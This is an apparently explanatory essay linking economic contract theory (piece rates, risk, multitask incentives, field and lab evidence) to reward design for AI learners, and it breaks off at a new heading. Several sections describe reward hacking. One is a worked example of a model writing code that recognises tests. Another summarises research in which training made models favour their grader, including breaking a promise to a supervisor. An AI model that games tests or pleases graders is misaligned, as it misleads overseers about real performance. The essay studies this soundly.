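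The result is extreme because they treat an hour on one task as a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. With r set to zero, their more general formula gives a milder result, in which the best bonus for a measured task equals the task's value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If a teacher's unit of basic skills and unit of creative work are each worth 1, and each extra unit of basic skills displaces 0.6 units of creative work, the best bonus is 0.4. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the bonus should exceed 1.

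Holmström and Milgrom also suggest removing the competing task. An employer who can't measure what a salesperson does for the firm can forbid the salesperson to sell other firms' products during working hours. Similarly, a designer can block some of a learner's actions, for example by denying a model access to the files that contain its tests. This is control over inputs, and the argument for it doesn't involve risk.

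### Weakening a learner's incentive

A learner can exploit a distorted measure as readily as a mechanic can, but lowering the piece rate affects them differently. The mechanic works less at b = 1/5 because effort is costly and the smaller reward justifies less of it. A learner with no private cost of effort moves towards the policy with the highest expected reward, and multiplying every reward by 1/5 doesn't change which policy that is. It may slow training down, since smaller rewards can mean smaller adjustments to the policy.

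The relative size of different rewards does matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask model to a self-driving car, which a designer can easily reward for arriving quickly but not for letting other drivers in. They suggest that the designer may have to make the reward for speed weaker than it could be, so that the unreliable reward for cooperation can have its full effect. This works only if the designer reduces the reward for speed without changing the reward for cooperation.

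With a single reward, something else has to oppose it. In language models this is usually the penalty for drifting away from the original model, or reference policy. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives response y, and π(y) the probability after training. The designer maximises the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r(y) is now the reward for the response and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, which requires this expression to be the same for every response. It follows that

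π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. The ratio of the reward's scale to β determines how strongly the learner pursues the measure, much as the piece rate does for an employee.

Suppose a model has to repair a computer program. It scores 0 if it gives up, 1 if it makes a real repair that passes some of the tests, and 2 if it writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Only the real repair has any value. Before training, the model gives up 50 percent of the time, makes a real repair 49 percent of the time and writes the test-recognising code 1 percent of the time.

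| Penalty strength β | Gives up | Real repair | Rigs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.7% | 77.6% | 11.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.9% | 46.9% | 52.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The best value for the penalty β is about 0.5. A stronger penalty makes the model give up too often, and a weaker one lets it rig the tests. As in the economic models, a moderate incentive is best, and the calculation does not depend on risk aversion.

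The resemblance to the mechanic's contract is only partial, because the mechanic's wasted effort is a real loss, while moving away from the reference policy does not in itself harm the designer. The penalty helps in this example because rigging the tests takes the place of real repairs, as speed took the place of care in the contractor's work. If a model merely added a flattering sentence to an otherwise good answer, the designer would lose little more than some computing time and would have less reason to weaken the incentive.

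How well the penalty works also depends on how well the untrained model behaves. If the untrained model had rigged the tests one time in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, the best β would have been about 0.23 and the trained model would have made real repairs 97 percent of the time. Similarly, *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a firm that measures some aspects of performance better than others should hire managers whose own preferences are biased towards the poorly measured ones. A designer can't recruit a learner with suitable preferences, but can choose or shape the policy from which training starts.

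### Models that learn to please their grader

A mechanic on commission knows that the shop counts billings. Language models can also form beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their output during training, and act on those beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes models more inclined to do so, a tendency they call reward-seeking.

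Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and the users preferred another; in the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style measured how far the model favoured the grader's preferences over the users'.

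An earlier version of the test described only one party's preference. It failed because models inferred that users probably liked whatever style the grader liked, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to serve the users. Describing opposite preferences for the grader and the users removed that ambiguity.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before it had received any safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more at later stages, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. They considered whether the later models had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the rise. The rise was clear on short programming problems but small and uncertain on some longer tasks.

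They also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. A late-stage copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty broke the promise 87 percent of the time. A copy with the reverse beliefs broke it 9 percent of the time. Early in training, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. Both early rates were well below the model's rate before it read any documents, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

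A further test used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, that training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points on one style of code. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the shorter account of the work, notes that these results fit Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

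These results suggest that distortion can affect a learner in a way the contract models leave out. In those models, an employer doesn't need to care why the mechanic does good work, as long as the shop keeps paying for it. But a designer usually stops rewarding a model once training ends. A model that behaved well only because it expected a grader to approve might then behave differently in use, and its training scores would not have revealed this. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run, not different penalty strengths, so their experiment doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the change.

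### When the agent knows what to do

So far, the principal has known which actions were valuable and has only had trouble measuring them. Prendergast doesn't assume this knowledge in the risk-neutral model behind his example of construction managers in Canada and Armenia.

In the simplest version, a manager can work on one of two projects. Project i yields pᵢ + e, where e is the manager's effort and pᵢ depends on local conditions. The manager knows p₁ and p₂, but headquarters knows only that each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of σ². So σ² describes uncertainty about what should be done, not noise in the pay. The manager also gets a small private benefit B from working on one of the projects, and headquarters doesn't know which.

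If headquarters pays for effort, the manager works as hard as is worthwhile, but on the project he likes, which is no better than average. Headquarters can instead measure output, which costs more, and let the manager keep all the output in return for a fixed fee. He then picks the better project, because the difference in output outweighs his small private benefit from the project he likes. The better project is the higher of two independent draws from this bell curve, which averages σ/√π, about 0.56σ.

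Output pay therefore gains σ/√π but has an extra measurement cost. It also loses B/2, because the better project is the manager's favourite only half the time. If the extra cost is 1 and B is 0.2, output pay is better when σ/√π exceeds 1.1, or σ is above about 1.95. Headquarters should therefore pay for effort at σ = 1 and for output at σ = 4. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for output pay, which is the opposite of the prediction from risk aversion.

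The threshold depends on the job. With three possible projects, the best is likely to be further above the average, so the threshold falls to about 1.34. Prendergast concludes that output pay is better suited to complex jobs, provided there is a good overall measure of performance. If the manager's favourite tends to be the better project anyway, headquarters has less reason to pay for output, so the threshold rises. At intermediate levels of uncertainty, headquarters may do best to rule out the least promising project, pay for effort, and let the manager choose among the rest.

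The argument for output pay depends on the manager's small private benefit, B. If B were zero, the manager would have no reason to avoid the better project. Prendergast assumes that he would then choose it even if headquarters paid only for effort, so output pay would have no purpose. A learner has no favourite project either, so the model, taken literally, implies that it should receive input pay.

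That reading would be a mistake, because a learner also lacks the manager's knowledge of p₁ and p₂ and has to find out which project is better from the rewards it receives. If the designer gives the same reward for effort on either project, the learner can't tell which is better and may settle on the worse one. Rewarding results gives it that information, so the conclusion that output pay suits uncertain settings also holds for learners. But the learner needs the reward to find out which project is better, whereas the manager's pay only had to stop him from ignoring what he knew. With an extra cost of 1 and no private benefit to lose, the threshold would be about 1.77, before counting the trials the learner needs to tell the projects apart.

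For some learners, the extra cost also disappears. A program can check the final answer to an arithmetic problem with very little computation, whereas somebody has to read the working to judge each step. Output pay is then the better choice even when there is little uncertainty about the right method.

### When uncertainty makes results easier to fake

Prendergast's result depends on a reliable measure of output. A project manager in Armenia might doctor the accounts to keep a failing project alive, and non-standard accounting could make this easier than in Canada. In another of Prendergast's examples, surgeons may avoid risky patients if their hospital rewards low mortality. Colleagues can easily notice this in a routine operation such as an appendectomy, but not in experimental surgery, where there are few guidelines to compare against.

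To capture this, he lets the measure overstate or understate the effect of effort by an amount that the manager knows and headquarters doesn't. If v is the variance of that distortion, the best piece rate is 1/(1 + v), and effort contributes 1/(2(1 + v)) to the surplus instead of 1/2. When v is unrelated to σ², distortion reduces the surplus from output pay by the same amount at every level of uncertainty, which only raises the threshold for using it. When v rises quickly with σ², Prendergast shows that the earlier pattern can reverse, with output pay in predictable settings and input pay in uncertain ones.

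In his formula, output pay is better again once uncertainty is large enough, because distorted effort can lose at most the 1/2 that effort contributes, while the gain from choosing the better project keeps growing with σ. But the formula includes only the distortion of effort, and the surgeon's measure also distorts the choice of patients. If the measure made a bad project look like the better one, the gain from delegation could disappear.

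A designer faces this problem when a learner works on something the designer doesn't understand well. A designer who cannot say how a good scientific argument should proceed may also be easily impressed by a bad one. The case for rewarding results is stronger for tasks such as chess, where the designer can always tell who won.

### Actions that nobody listed

Prendergast's headquarters knows what the projects are but not which is best. The principal in Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) knows only some of the actions the agent could take, and judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could yield across all the other actions the agent might have. Both sides are risk-neutral, and pay cannot fall below zero. Carroll proved that the best contract gives the agent a fixed share of output.

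Suppose the principal knows of one way to do the job, which costs the agent 25 and produces 100 on average. If the agent receives half of the output, he nets 50 − 25 = 25. He will switch to an unknown option only if he nets at least as much from it, so it must pay him at least 25 on average and therefore produce at least 50. The principal keeps the other half, which is at least 25 on average, and no other share guarantees more. A bonus for reaching a target offers less protection, because the agent may know a way to reach the target that costs him little and produces almost nothing else of value.

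The share of one half doesn't matter for a learner, because the designer gives up nothing by rewarding it. The protection from a linear reward does carry over. If the reward is proportional to what the designer values, a learner that discovers an unexpected way to increase its average reward must also increase the average value. This protection works only if the designer can measure that value. The boat-racing system also found an option that nobody had listed, but it was rewarded with points that were not proportional to progress in the race.

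Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe such failures as a form of incomplete contracting. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. A reward function also assigns a number to whatever the learner does, but those numbers reflect what people want only in the circumstances the designer considered, and elsewhere they can be badly wrong.

They illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function covers only boxes. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because courts, employers and custom add terms that nobody wrote down. The person might otherwise have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers could write all such terms into a reward.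 Even a rule against disturbing the surroundings would fail if the boxes held urgent medical supplies and nobody cared about the vase. They suggest building systems that can consult a community's norms as people do.

They also reinterpret the sale of the job. When a contract leaves too much unspecified, it can be best to sell the whole firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of each decision. The equivalent for a learner would be a reward that reflects everything people care about. As a partial step, they propose that a system for labeling photographs on a social network might be rewarded for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for its labels.

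Few employees would accept such a contract for labelling photographs, because their pay would depend almost entirely on events beyond their control. A learner could be trained under the same contract, but a single label has so little effect on advertising revenue that training might need an enormous number of examples to detect it. Some company-wide measures are also poorly aligned. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research suggesting that a social network that maximises clicks may drive its users away in the long run.

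## Field data on risk and output pay

The linear model predicts that pay will be tied less closely to output where output depends more on luck. Economists have looked for this pattern among executives, tenant farmers and franchisees, and have mostly not found it.

### Counting the studies

Prendergast gathered the tests available in 2002 and counted a relationship only if it was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

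| Occupation | Studies | Less output pay where risk is greater (as predicted) | More output pay where risk is greater | No significant relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchisees | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The evidence for the theory is strongest for executives, but even there as many studies contradict it as support it. Seven more studies, of groups such as sales staff, Japanese subcontractors and Californian gold miners, show no consistent pattern. This count weights weak and strong studies equally, and two of the three sharecropping studies are by the same economists, Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck. Prendergast also mentions publication bias. If journals prefer results that confirm a well-known theory, the unpublished results would be even less favourable to it.

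### How researchers measured risk

For a chief executive, the closest thing to a piece rate is how much pay changes with the firm's value. Aggarwal and Samwick (1998), in *The Other Side of the Tradeoff*, compared this sensitivity with the volatility of share prices at large corporations. As predicted, the sensitivity was roughly ten times as high at the least volatile firms as at the most volatile. But they found little sign that firms judge executives against other firms' performance. That is odd if risk is the reason for weak incentives, because rivals' share prices are public and the comparison would cost a board almost nothing.

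A farm tenant who pays a fixed cash rent keeps the whole crop, so b = 1, as in the sale of the job. Under a crop-share lease, the landowner takes part of the harvest instead of cash, which weakens the tenant's incentive but reduces the tenant's risk. If risk aversion is the reason for sharing, share leases should be more common where harvests are less predictable.

Allen and Lueck (1999), in *The Role of Risk in Contract Choice*, tested this with more than 4,000 leases from Nebraska, South Dakota, Louisiana and British Columbia. They measured risk by how much a crop's average yield across a county or region varied over ten to fifteen years. Variation in a tenant's own harvest would have been a poor measure, because it depends partly on how hard the tenant works, which in turn depends on the lease. The average county had several hundred farms, so differences in individual effort largely cancelled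 out, leaving mainly the effects of weather and pests.

They ran 46 regressions on the American leases, each testing whether share leases for a particular crop were more common where its yield varied more. None showed a significant effect in that direction, and 11 showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. A second set of 46 regressions, on the size of the tenant's share, gave the predicted result four times and the opposite result 14 times. These are not independent tests, since each set uses the same 14 samples of leases with two or four measures of risk, and one sample has only 18 leases. Still, the results show little sign of the pattern the theory predicts. Louisiana sugarcane, for example, has one of the steadiest yields in the data, yet 78 percent of its leases were share leases.

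A restaurant chain can run an outlet itself, with a manager whose pay depends little on results, or let a franchisee own the business and pay a royalty on its sales. A lower royalty gives the franchisee a stronger incentive, because the franchisee keeps more of each extra sale (Lafontaine and Slade 2010, *Inter-Firm Contracts*). Prendergast describes a 1992 study in which Lafontaine measured risk by the likelihood of bankruptcy. Franchising was more common where that risk was higher, the reverse of what risk aversion predicts.

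Only the franchising studies compare output pay with something close to input pay. Share tenants still receive part of the crop, and even executives at volatile firms usually own some shares. The farm and executive studies therefore test whether risk weakens output pay, and give only indirect evidence on whether risk leads anyone to pay for inputs.

### Responsibility that the data leave out

Prendergast's explanation is that researchers rarely observe how much responsibility a worker has. If firms delegate more in uncertain markets, as in his Armenian example, a researcher who records only uncertainty and pay may find that output pay rises with uncertainty, even if risk aversion alone would lower it.

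He cites a 1971 study by Rao of farmers in Andhra Pradesh, India. Tobacco yields were much less certain than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and so carry all the risk. Rao attributed this to tobacco farmers having more decisions to make. Land suited to rice is usually unsuited to other crops, so rice farmers could do little when prices changed. A 10 percent rise in the relative price of rice increased the area planted by less than 1 percent.

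In eight other studies that Prendergast lists, chains were more likely to franchise outlets that were hard to supervise, such as those far from headquarters. Firms seem to pay for inputs where supervision is easy. But this fits both his explanation and the older one, because an employer worried about a manager's risk aversion would also supervise where it was easy and use output pay elsewhere.

Prendergast knew of two studies that tested the link between delegation and output pay, by MacLeod and Parent (1999) and Nagar (2001). Both found that people with more discretion had pay tied more strongly to output. A fuller test would compare people with similar responsibilities to see whether the link between risk and output pay disappears or turns negative.

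Lafontaine's study comes close to this, because franchisees have broadly similar freedom. Royalties were lower where bankruptcy was more likely, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Prendergast takes this as support for his model, in which risk should affect the decision to franchise but not the terms. The result does not support the older theory, because if the royalty is what the franchisee pays, a lower one means stronger incentives in riskier businesses.

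### Who takes the risky jobs

People also choose their work, and those who mind risk least may choose the riskiest work. Suppose a safe crop has a variance of 1, a risky crop has a variance of 4, and c = 1. In the linear model, a farmer with r = 0.5 should keep 2/3 of the safe crop but only 1/3 of the risky one. Now suppose cautious farmers (r = 1) grow the safe crop and bolder farmers (r = 0.1) grow the risky one. The best shares are then 1/2 and about 0.71. A researcher who can't observe r would find stronger output pay where risk is greater, even though every contract follows the formula.

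Ackerberg and Botticini (2002), in *Endogenous Matching and the Empirical Determinants of Contract Form*, studied this problem in leases from early Renaissance Tuscany. They used a tenant's wealth as a proxy for the ability to bear risk. Matching can hide the effect of wealth. If wealthier tenants take on the riskier crops, which call for more sharing, they may seem no more inclined than others to pay a fixed rent. After correcting for matching, Ackerberg and Botticini found that wealthier tenants were more likely to pay a fixed rent, as risk-sharing theory predicts. But limited liability could produce the same pattern, because a wealthy tenant can still pay the rent after a bad harvest.

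In *The Role of Risk in Farmland Contract Choices*, Arnold, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a 2018 Kansas survey in which tenants and their landowners rated their own willingness to take financial risks from 1 to 10. Among 113 matched pairs, each extra point for the landowner lowered the chance of a cash rent by about 5 percentage points, and each extra point for the tenant raised it by about 6. Both results fit the idea that the party more willing to take risks bears more of the risk. Risk-tolerant tenants tended to rent from risk-tolerant landowners, so the tenant's effect largely disappeared when the landowner's attitude was left out, which is the kind of error described in the matching argument.

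Including these attitudes did not bring the result for risk itself into line with the prediction. When the variability of revenue was higher by 1% of average revenue, the chance of a cash rent was about 2 percentage points higher, whether or not the regression included the attitudes. The estimate is imprecise, but it again suggests that tenants bear more of the risk where revenue is more variable.

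Arnold and colleagues call this consistent with risk-sharing, but their derivation mistakenly sets the landowner's share where the cash rent a tenant would accept is lowest, not highest. Ordinary risk-sharing implies the opposite, that riskier land should have more share leases. If two equally risk-averse people split a harvest evenly, their combined risk premium is half of what the tenant alone would need, because each premium is proportional to the square of the share. This saving grows with the variance of the harvest.

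Some other recent farm studies did find that pattern. Arnold and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Qiu, Goodwin and Gervais in which cash rents were less common where risk was higher, and a 2018 study of Pacific Northwest wheat farmers in which they were less common where rain and snow varied more. The newer farm evidence is therefore more mixed than the three studies Prendergast counted, which all agreed.

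### Poor measures and other explanations

Researchers may also have measured risk badly. Allen and Lueck object that Lafontaine's measure depends on how the firms behave. Relying on one shop for all their income may make someone more likely to go bankrupt, so the contract could be causing the risk. Random errors in the measure would tend to push estimates towards zero, which might explain why some studies found no relationship, but such errors don't so easily explain significant results in the wrong direction.

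Limited liability can explain those results without risk aversion. Budde and Kräkel's *Limited Liability and the Risk-Incentive Relationship* studies how a bonus changes when the measure of success becomes less reliable. In the earlier example, careful work raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 at a cost of 10, and the agent needed a bonus of 25. If one report in ten is now wrong, a careful agent appears successful 74 percent of the time and a careless one 42 percent, so the bonus has to rise to 10/0.32, or about 31. The principal will pay it as long as success is worth more than about 58. A noisier measure therefore leads to a larger bonus, whereas in the linear model it leads to a smaller piece rate.

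Weak output pay doesn't always require risk aversion either. Lafontaine and Slade describe a model in which the franchisor also has work to do, such as maintaining the brand. A franchisor who received no share of the revenue would have little reason to do this work, so even two risk-neutral parties should split the revenue. The model also fits the finding that contracts are often much the same for everyone. If chains set royalties to suit each franchisee's risk aversion, the rates should vary among franchisees.

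### The size of the premium

The missing correlation weakens the claim that risk is the main reason for input pay, even among people. Risk premiums may still exist, because delegation, matching or a pay floor could hide their effect on contracts. A more direct test is whether people with riskier pay earn more.

In *How Large Is the Pay Premium From Executive Incentive Compensation?*, Albuquerque, Albuquerque and colleagues (2023) used the detailed terms of American chief executives' contracts to simulate how much each executive's pay for the year could vary. The contracts used 4.5 performance measures on average. Executives with more uncertain pay earned more, and an increase of one standard deviation in uncertainty was associated with extra pay worth 13.5 percent of the total.

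Economists often express this kind of risk aversion relative to a person's wealth. The estimate implies a coefficient of about one, whereas earlier studies assumed two or three. Someone with a coefficient of one would give up about 0.5 percent of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing a tenth of it. Someone with a coefficient of three would give up about 1.5 percent.

Part of the 13.5 percent may not be compensation for risk. If a bonus cannot fall below zero, a wider spread of results raises average pay, even for a risk-neutral executive. But chief executives may need less compensation for risk than most employees. Albuquerque and colleagues found a smaller premium among executives with more wealth tied up in their firms, so a tenant farmer or a typist might need a larger one in proportion to their pay.

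## Experiments with input and output pay

In field data, it is hard to separate the effect of a contract from the reasons somebody chose it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning contracts at random, or by designing a job where they know how much luck is involved.

### Maternity care in Karnataka

*Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with private maternity-care providers in rural Karnataka, in southern India. Most of the 135 providers in the final sample were doctors. The researchers had randomly assigned 38 of them to input pay, 53 to output pay and 44 to a control group without performance pay. All three groups received the same official guidelines on good care and a small payment for taking part.

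Output pay depended on how often a provider's patients suffered heavy bleeding after birth, sepsis or pre-eclampsia (a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure). For heavy bleeding, the leading cause of maternal death, a provider earned 850 rupees for every percentage point below a rate of 35 percent, so a rate of 25 percent earned 8,500 rupees. A provider also earned 15,000 rupees if none of the newborns died.

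Input pay depended on how closely providers followed World Health Organization guidelines in five areas, from care during pregnancy to advice on looking after a newborn. For care during childbirth, a provider who carried out more than 65 percent of the recommended steps earned 750 rupees for each extra percentage point. Each contract paid at most about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), slightly more than 15 percent of a specialist doctor's salary, and providers could not lose money under either.

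The researchers interviewed 2,895 mothers about their symptoms and care, usually one to three weeks after the birth. They used the mothers' answers rather than the providers' own reports because providers would have had a reason to hide bad results. To find questions that mothers could answer accurately, the researchers had nurses observe 150 deliveries and compared the nurses' records with what the mothers later remembered.

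In the control group, 36.5 percent of mothers had a haemorrhage. The rate was 8.4 percentage points lower under input pay and 7.4 points lower under output pay, a reduction of about 21 percent in both groups. The difference between the two contracts could easily be due to chance.

None of the other three outcomes changed significantly. Mohanan and colleagues had not expected much change in pre-eclampsia, which providers can do little to prevent, or in newborn deaths, most of which have causes other than complications in childbirth. They included these two outcomes mainly so that providers would not neglect them.

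It is less clear how the providers reduced haemorrhage. Clinics in both incentive groups were about 7 percentage points more likely than control clinics to stock drugs that reduce bleeding, but 93 percent of control clinics already stocked them. Under input pay, none of the five summary scores for following the guidelines rose significantly, even though the contract paid providers to follow them. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that the scores combine many steps, only a few of which affect bleeding.

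Providers on output pay also gave mothers less advice about newborn care, despite the 15,000-rupee bonus. Before the trial, about 35 percent of providers had rated newborn deaths as the hardest of the four outcomes to improve, and providers generally blamed them on care at home. A provider who thinks advice won't save lives has little reason to give it for a bonus that depends on survival. Input pay rewarded the advice itself, and providers on that contract did not cut back on it.

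### Why output pay cost four times as much

Providers on input pay earned an average of 13,850 rupees, and those on output pay earned 56,812. In an early draft, *The Costs of Asymmetric Information in Performance Contracts* (2016), Mohanan, Miller and colleagues interpreted this gap as the cost of making providers bear risk. By 2019 they wrote only that it "potentially" reflected a risk premium, and they declined to draw conclusions about the efficiency of the two kinds of contract.

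Input pay achieved the same reduction in haemorrhage for less money. J-PAL, a network of researchers who study poverty, therefore calls input pay more cost-effective in its summary of the trial, *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*. But the trial tested only one set of payment rates, which the researchers chose to fit a fixed budget because they did not know how providers would respond. If providers on output pay would have worked just as hard for half the rate, their rate was higher than it needed to be.

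The providers' earnings depended largely on where the researchers had set the thresholds, so the gap is not an estimate of the risk premium either. The providers did not bargain over their contracts, and nobody asked them how little they would accept.

The newborn bonus was larger than the average input payment. At the control group's death rate of 1.2 percent, a provider with 21 patients in the survey had about a three-in-four chance of earning it without changing anything. A provider whose patients had no haemorrhages would have earned 29,750 rupees for that, or 44,750 with the newborn bonus. The average output payment was 12,000 rupees more than this combined amount. At least that difference must have come from the payments for sepsis and pre-eclampsia, two conditions the contract had not reduced.

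Output pay exposed providers to risk. The researchers interviewed about 21 mothers per provider, so if a provider's true haemorrhage rate was 28 percent, the measured rate would typically have been off by about 10 percentage points. An error of that size would have changed the provider's pay by about 8,000 rupees. But the trial does not show how much more providers would have demanded to bear this risk.

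The researchers also measured the providers' own risk aversion and found that it made no significant difference to how much either contract reduced haemorrhage. In the linear model, an agent's effort under a given contract doesn't depend on risk aversion, so this result isn't evidence against a risk premium.

### Agents who do not know what works

About 59 percent of the providers had advanced training in obstetrics. Under output pay, these providers had haemorrhage rates about 9 percentage points lower than the others. Under input pay, the difference was about 5 points and not statistically significant. The estimates below, calculated from the trial's results, compare each group with control providers with the same level of training.

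| Provider's training | Change in haemorrhage under input pay | Change in haemorrhage under output pay |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | −10.6 points | −10.1 points |
| Not advanced | −5.2 points | −0.7 points |

The highly trained providers did about equally well under both contracts, while the others seem to have achieved almost nothing under output pay. Output pay made the highly trained providers 36 percentage points more likely to report trying new strategies, but their results were no better than under input pay.

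These estimates are imprecise. The 9-point difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and is not significant once the researchers also account for how well equipped the clinics were. In the published version of *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) conclude only that highly trained providers "may have performed better" under output pay.

They argue that output pay works well only if the agent knows how results are produced. In their model, health depends on two inputs, and less-skilled providers have mistaken beliefs about how much each one helps. Under output pay, these providers choose the wrong mixture because they rely on those beliefs when trying to improve health. Their beliefs do not matter under input pay, because they are paid for the inputs whether or not they expect them to work.

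Suppose a unit of effort on giving the right drug is worth 1 and a unit on a useless routine is worth nothing, but a provider believes that each is worth 1/2. Effort costs a₁²/2 + a₂²/2, as in Gibbons's model, so a provider who keeps the full value of the output puts 1/2 into each. The work is worth 1/2 and the effort costs 1/4, which leaves a surplus of 1/4. If the health authority instead pays 1 for each unit of effort on the drug and nothing for the routine, the provider puts one unit into the drug and the surplus is 1/2.

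The mistaken belief does the same damage as a distorted measure, even though the authority measures output perfectly. The calculation includes no risk premium, so this is a second reason for input pay that holds for risk-neutral agents. This reason applies only when the principal knows better than the agent what to do, and Prendergast's headquarters did not in the Armenian example. Ignorance may not fully explain the Karnataka results, because the less-trained providers on output pay had the same guidelines and could have followed them.

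An untrained learner is an extreme case of an agent who does not know what works. If its designer knows, the designer has a reason to reward the right steps, even though the learner is indifferent to risk. But a learner is scored on many attempts, so it may discover what works from results alone. The providers could not learn this way, because they received a single incentive payment at the end of the trial.

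Ignorance hurts a learner most when success is rare. Suppose a task has ten steps and an untrained learner gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts, and if only the result counts, the rest score zero. Rewarding correct steps would give the learner information from the start. A designer could also train the learner on examples of good work first, much as a medical school trains obstetricians, and then reward results.

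### Laboratory tests of risk and incentives

The Karnataka trial did not vary the amount of luck in providers' pay, so it could not test whether risk weakens output pay. Chowdhury and Karakostas (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the ‘tenuous trade-off’ between risk and incentives*, varied it in an experiment with 360 students at the University of East Anglia. Half played employers, who offered a fixed wage and a piece rate. The other half played employees, who could reject the offer, or accept it and choose a number e between 5 and 10 as their effort instead of doing real work. Effort cost the employee e² and earned the employer 50e, in a currency that the researchers later exchanged for pounds.

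In one version, the piece rate applied to the employee's exact effort. In another, it applied to effort plus a random number with an average of zero and a variance of 2.5. The random number did not affect the employer's profit, so employers bore no risk.

The linear model predicts a piece rate of 20 without noise, which is just enough to make an employee choose the maximum effort of 10. With noise, it predicts 50/(1 + 2rσ²), or about 13.4 at the students' average risk aversion. Employers offered an average of 16.5 without noise and 14.4 with it. The piece rate was lower with noise, as predicted, but by 13 percent instead of a third. In a third version, where the noise also affected the employer's profit, the average offer was 15.4, which was not significantly different from the average in either of the other versions.

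For a given contract, noise made no difference to the employees' effort, as the model predicts. But employees worked a little harder when the fixed wage was higher, which the model does not predict. Chowdhury and Karakostas suggest that employees were returning the favour of a higher wage. A designer can't expect a learning system to return favours in this way.

The evidence on individual risk attitudes is weaker. Employers did not know how risk-averse their employees were, so Chowdhury and Karakostas assumed that employers would judge employees' risk aversion by their own. They report that more risk-averse employers offered lower piece rates, as this assumption implies. But in their estimates, the relationship disappeared or reversed when only the employee faced noise, where it should have been clearest.

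*Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* (Corgnet and Hernán-González, 2019), an earlier experiment, found a similar drop in piece rates. Participants did real work, adding up numbers, and when output was noisier, employers raised fixed pay and lowered the piece rate by about 8 percent. Unexpectedly, the employees produced more in the noisy version. One explanation is loss aversion, a tendency to mind losses more than one enjoys gains of the same size. People who hate to earn less than they expected may work harder when bad luck could leave them short.

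These experiments rule out several explanations for the missing pattern in field data, such as delegation and bold people choosing risky jobs. With those removed, risk does seem to weaken output pay, but only slightly. The experiments don't show whether employers would pay for supervision, because the only alternative to a piece rate was a fixed wage.

### When people misjudge the odds

Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Against the Odds!*, asked agents for the smallest fixed payment they would accept alongside each of several piece rates, which was the information missing in Karnataka. They found a trade-off between risk and incentives even among risk-seeking agents, who preferred a gamble to a sure sum with the same average.

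Their explanation is that people distort probabilities. Consider a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning $9 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1, which averages zero. Someone who treats the 10 percent chance as 15 percent will value the gamble at 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = $0.50 and gladly take it. If the stakes are a thousand times higher, the same person may refuse, because losing $1,000 would hurt too much. A higher piece rate also raises the stakes, so an employer may still have to limit the rate for someone who enjoys small gambles.

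The laboratory evidence is not entirely consistent. Corgnet and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Dohmen and colleagues in which agents did not ask for lower piece rates when output was risky.

When people overweight small probabilities, an employer can benefit from making their pay risky. In an experiment reported in *Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities* (González-Jiménez, 2021), people performed better under contracts that paid out with a small probability than under traditional ones. González-Jiménez (2024) shows that such contracts can motivate people without raising their average pay. For example, a client could replace three cents per typed sentence with a one-in-ten chance of thirty cents. A typist who treats that chance as 15 percent would work as if each sentence earned 4.5 cents. A learner trained to maximise its average reward would gain no extra incentive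 from the change, and its rewards would be noisier.

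## Theory of what reward variance does to a learner

Noisy rewards slow learning even when the learner is indifferent to risk. The designer doesn't know each action's average reward in advance, so the learner has to estimate it by trying the actions. When rewards vary by chance, it takes more tries to find out which action is better.

### A choice between two actions

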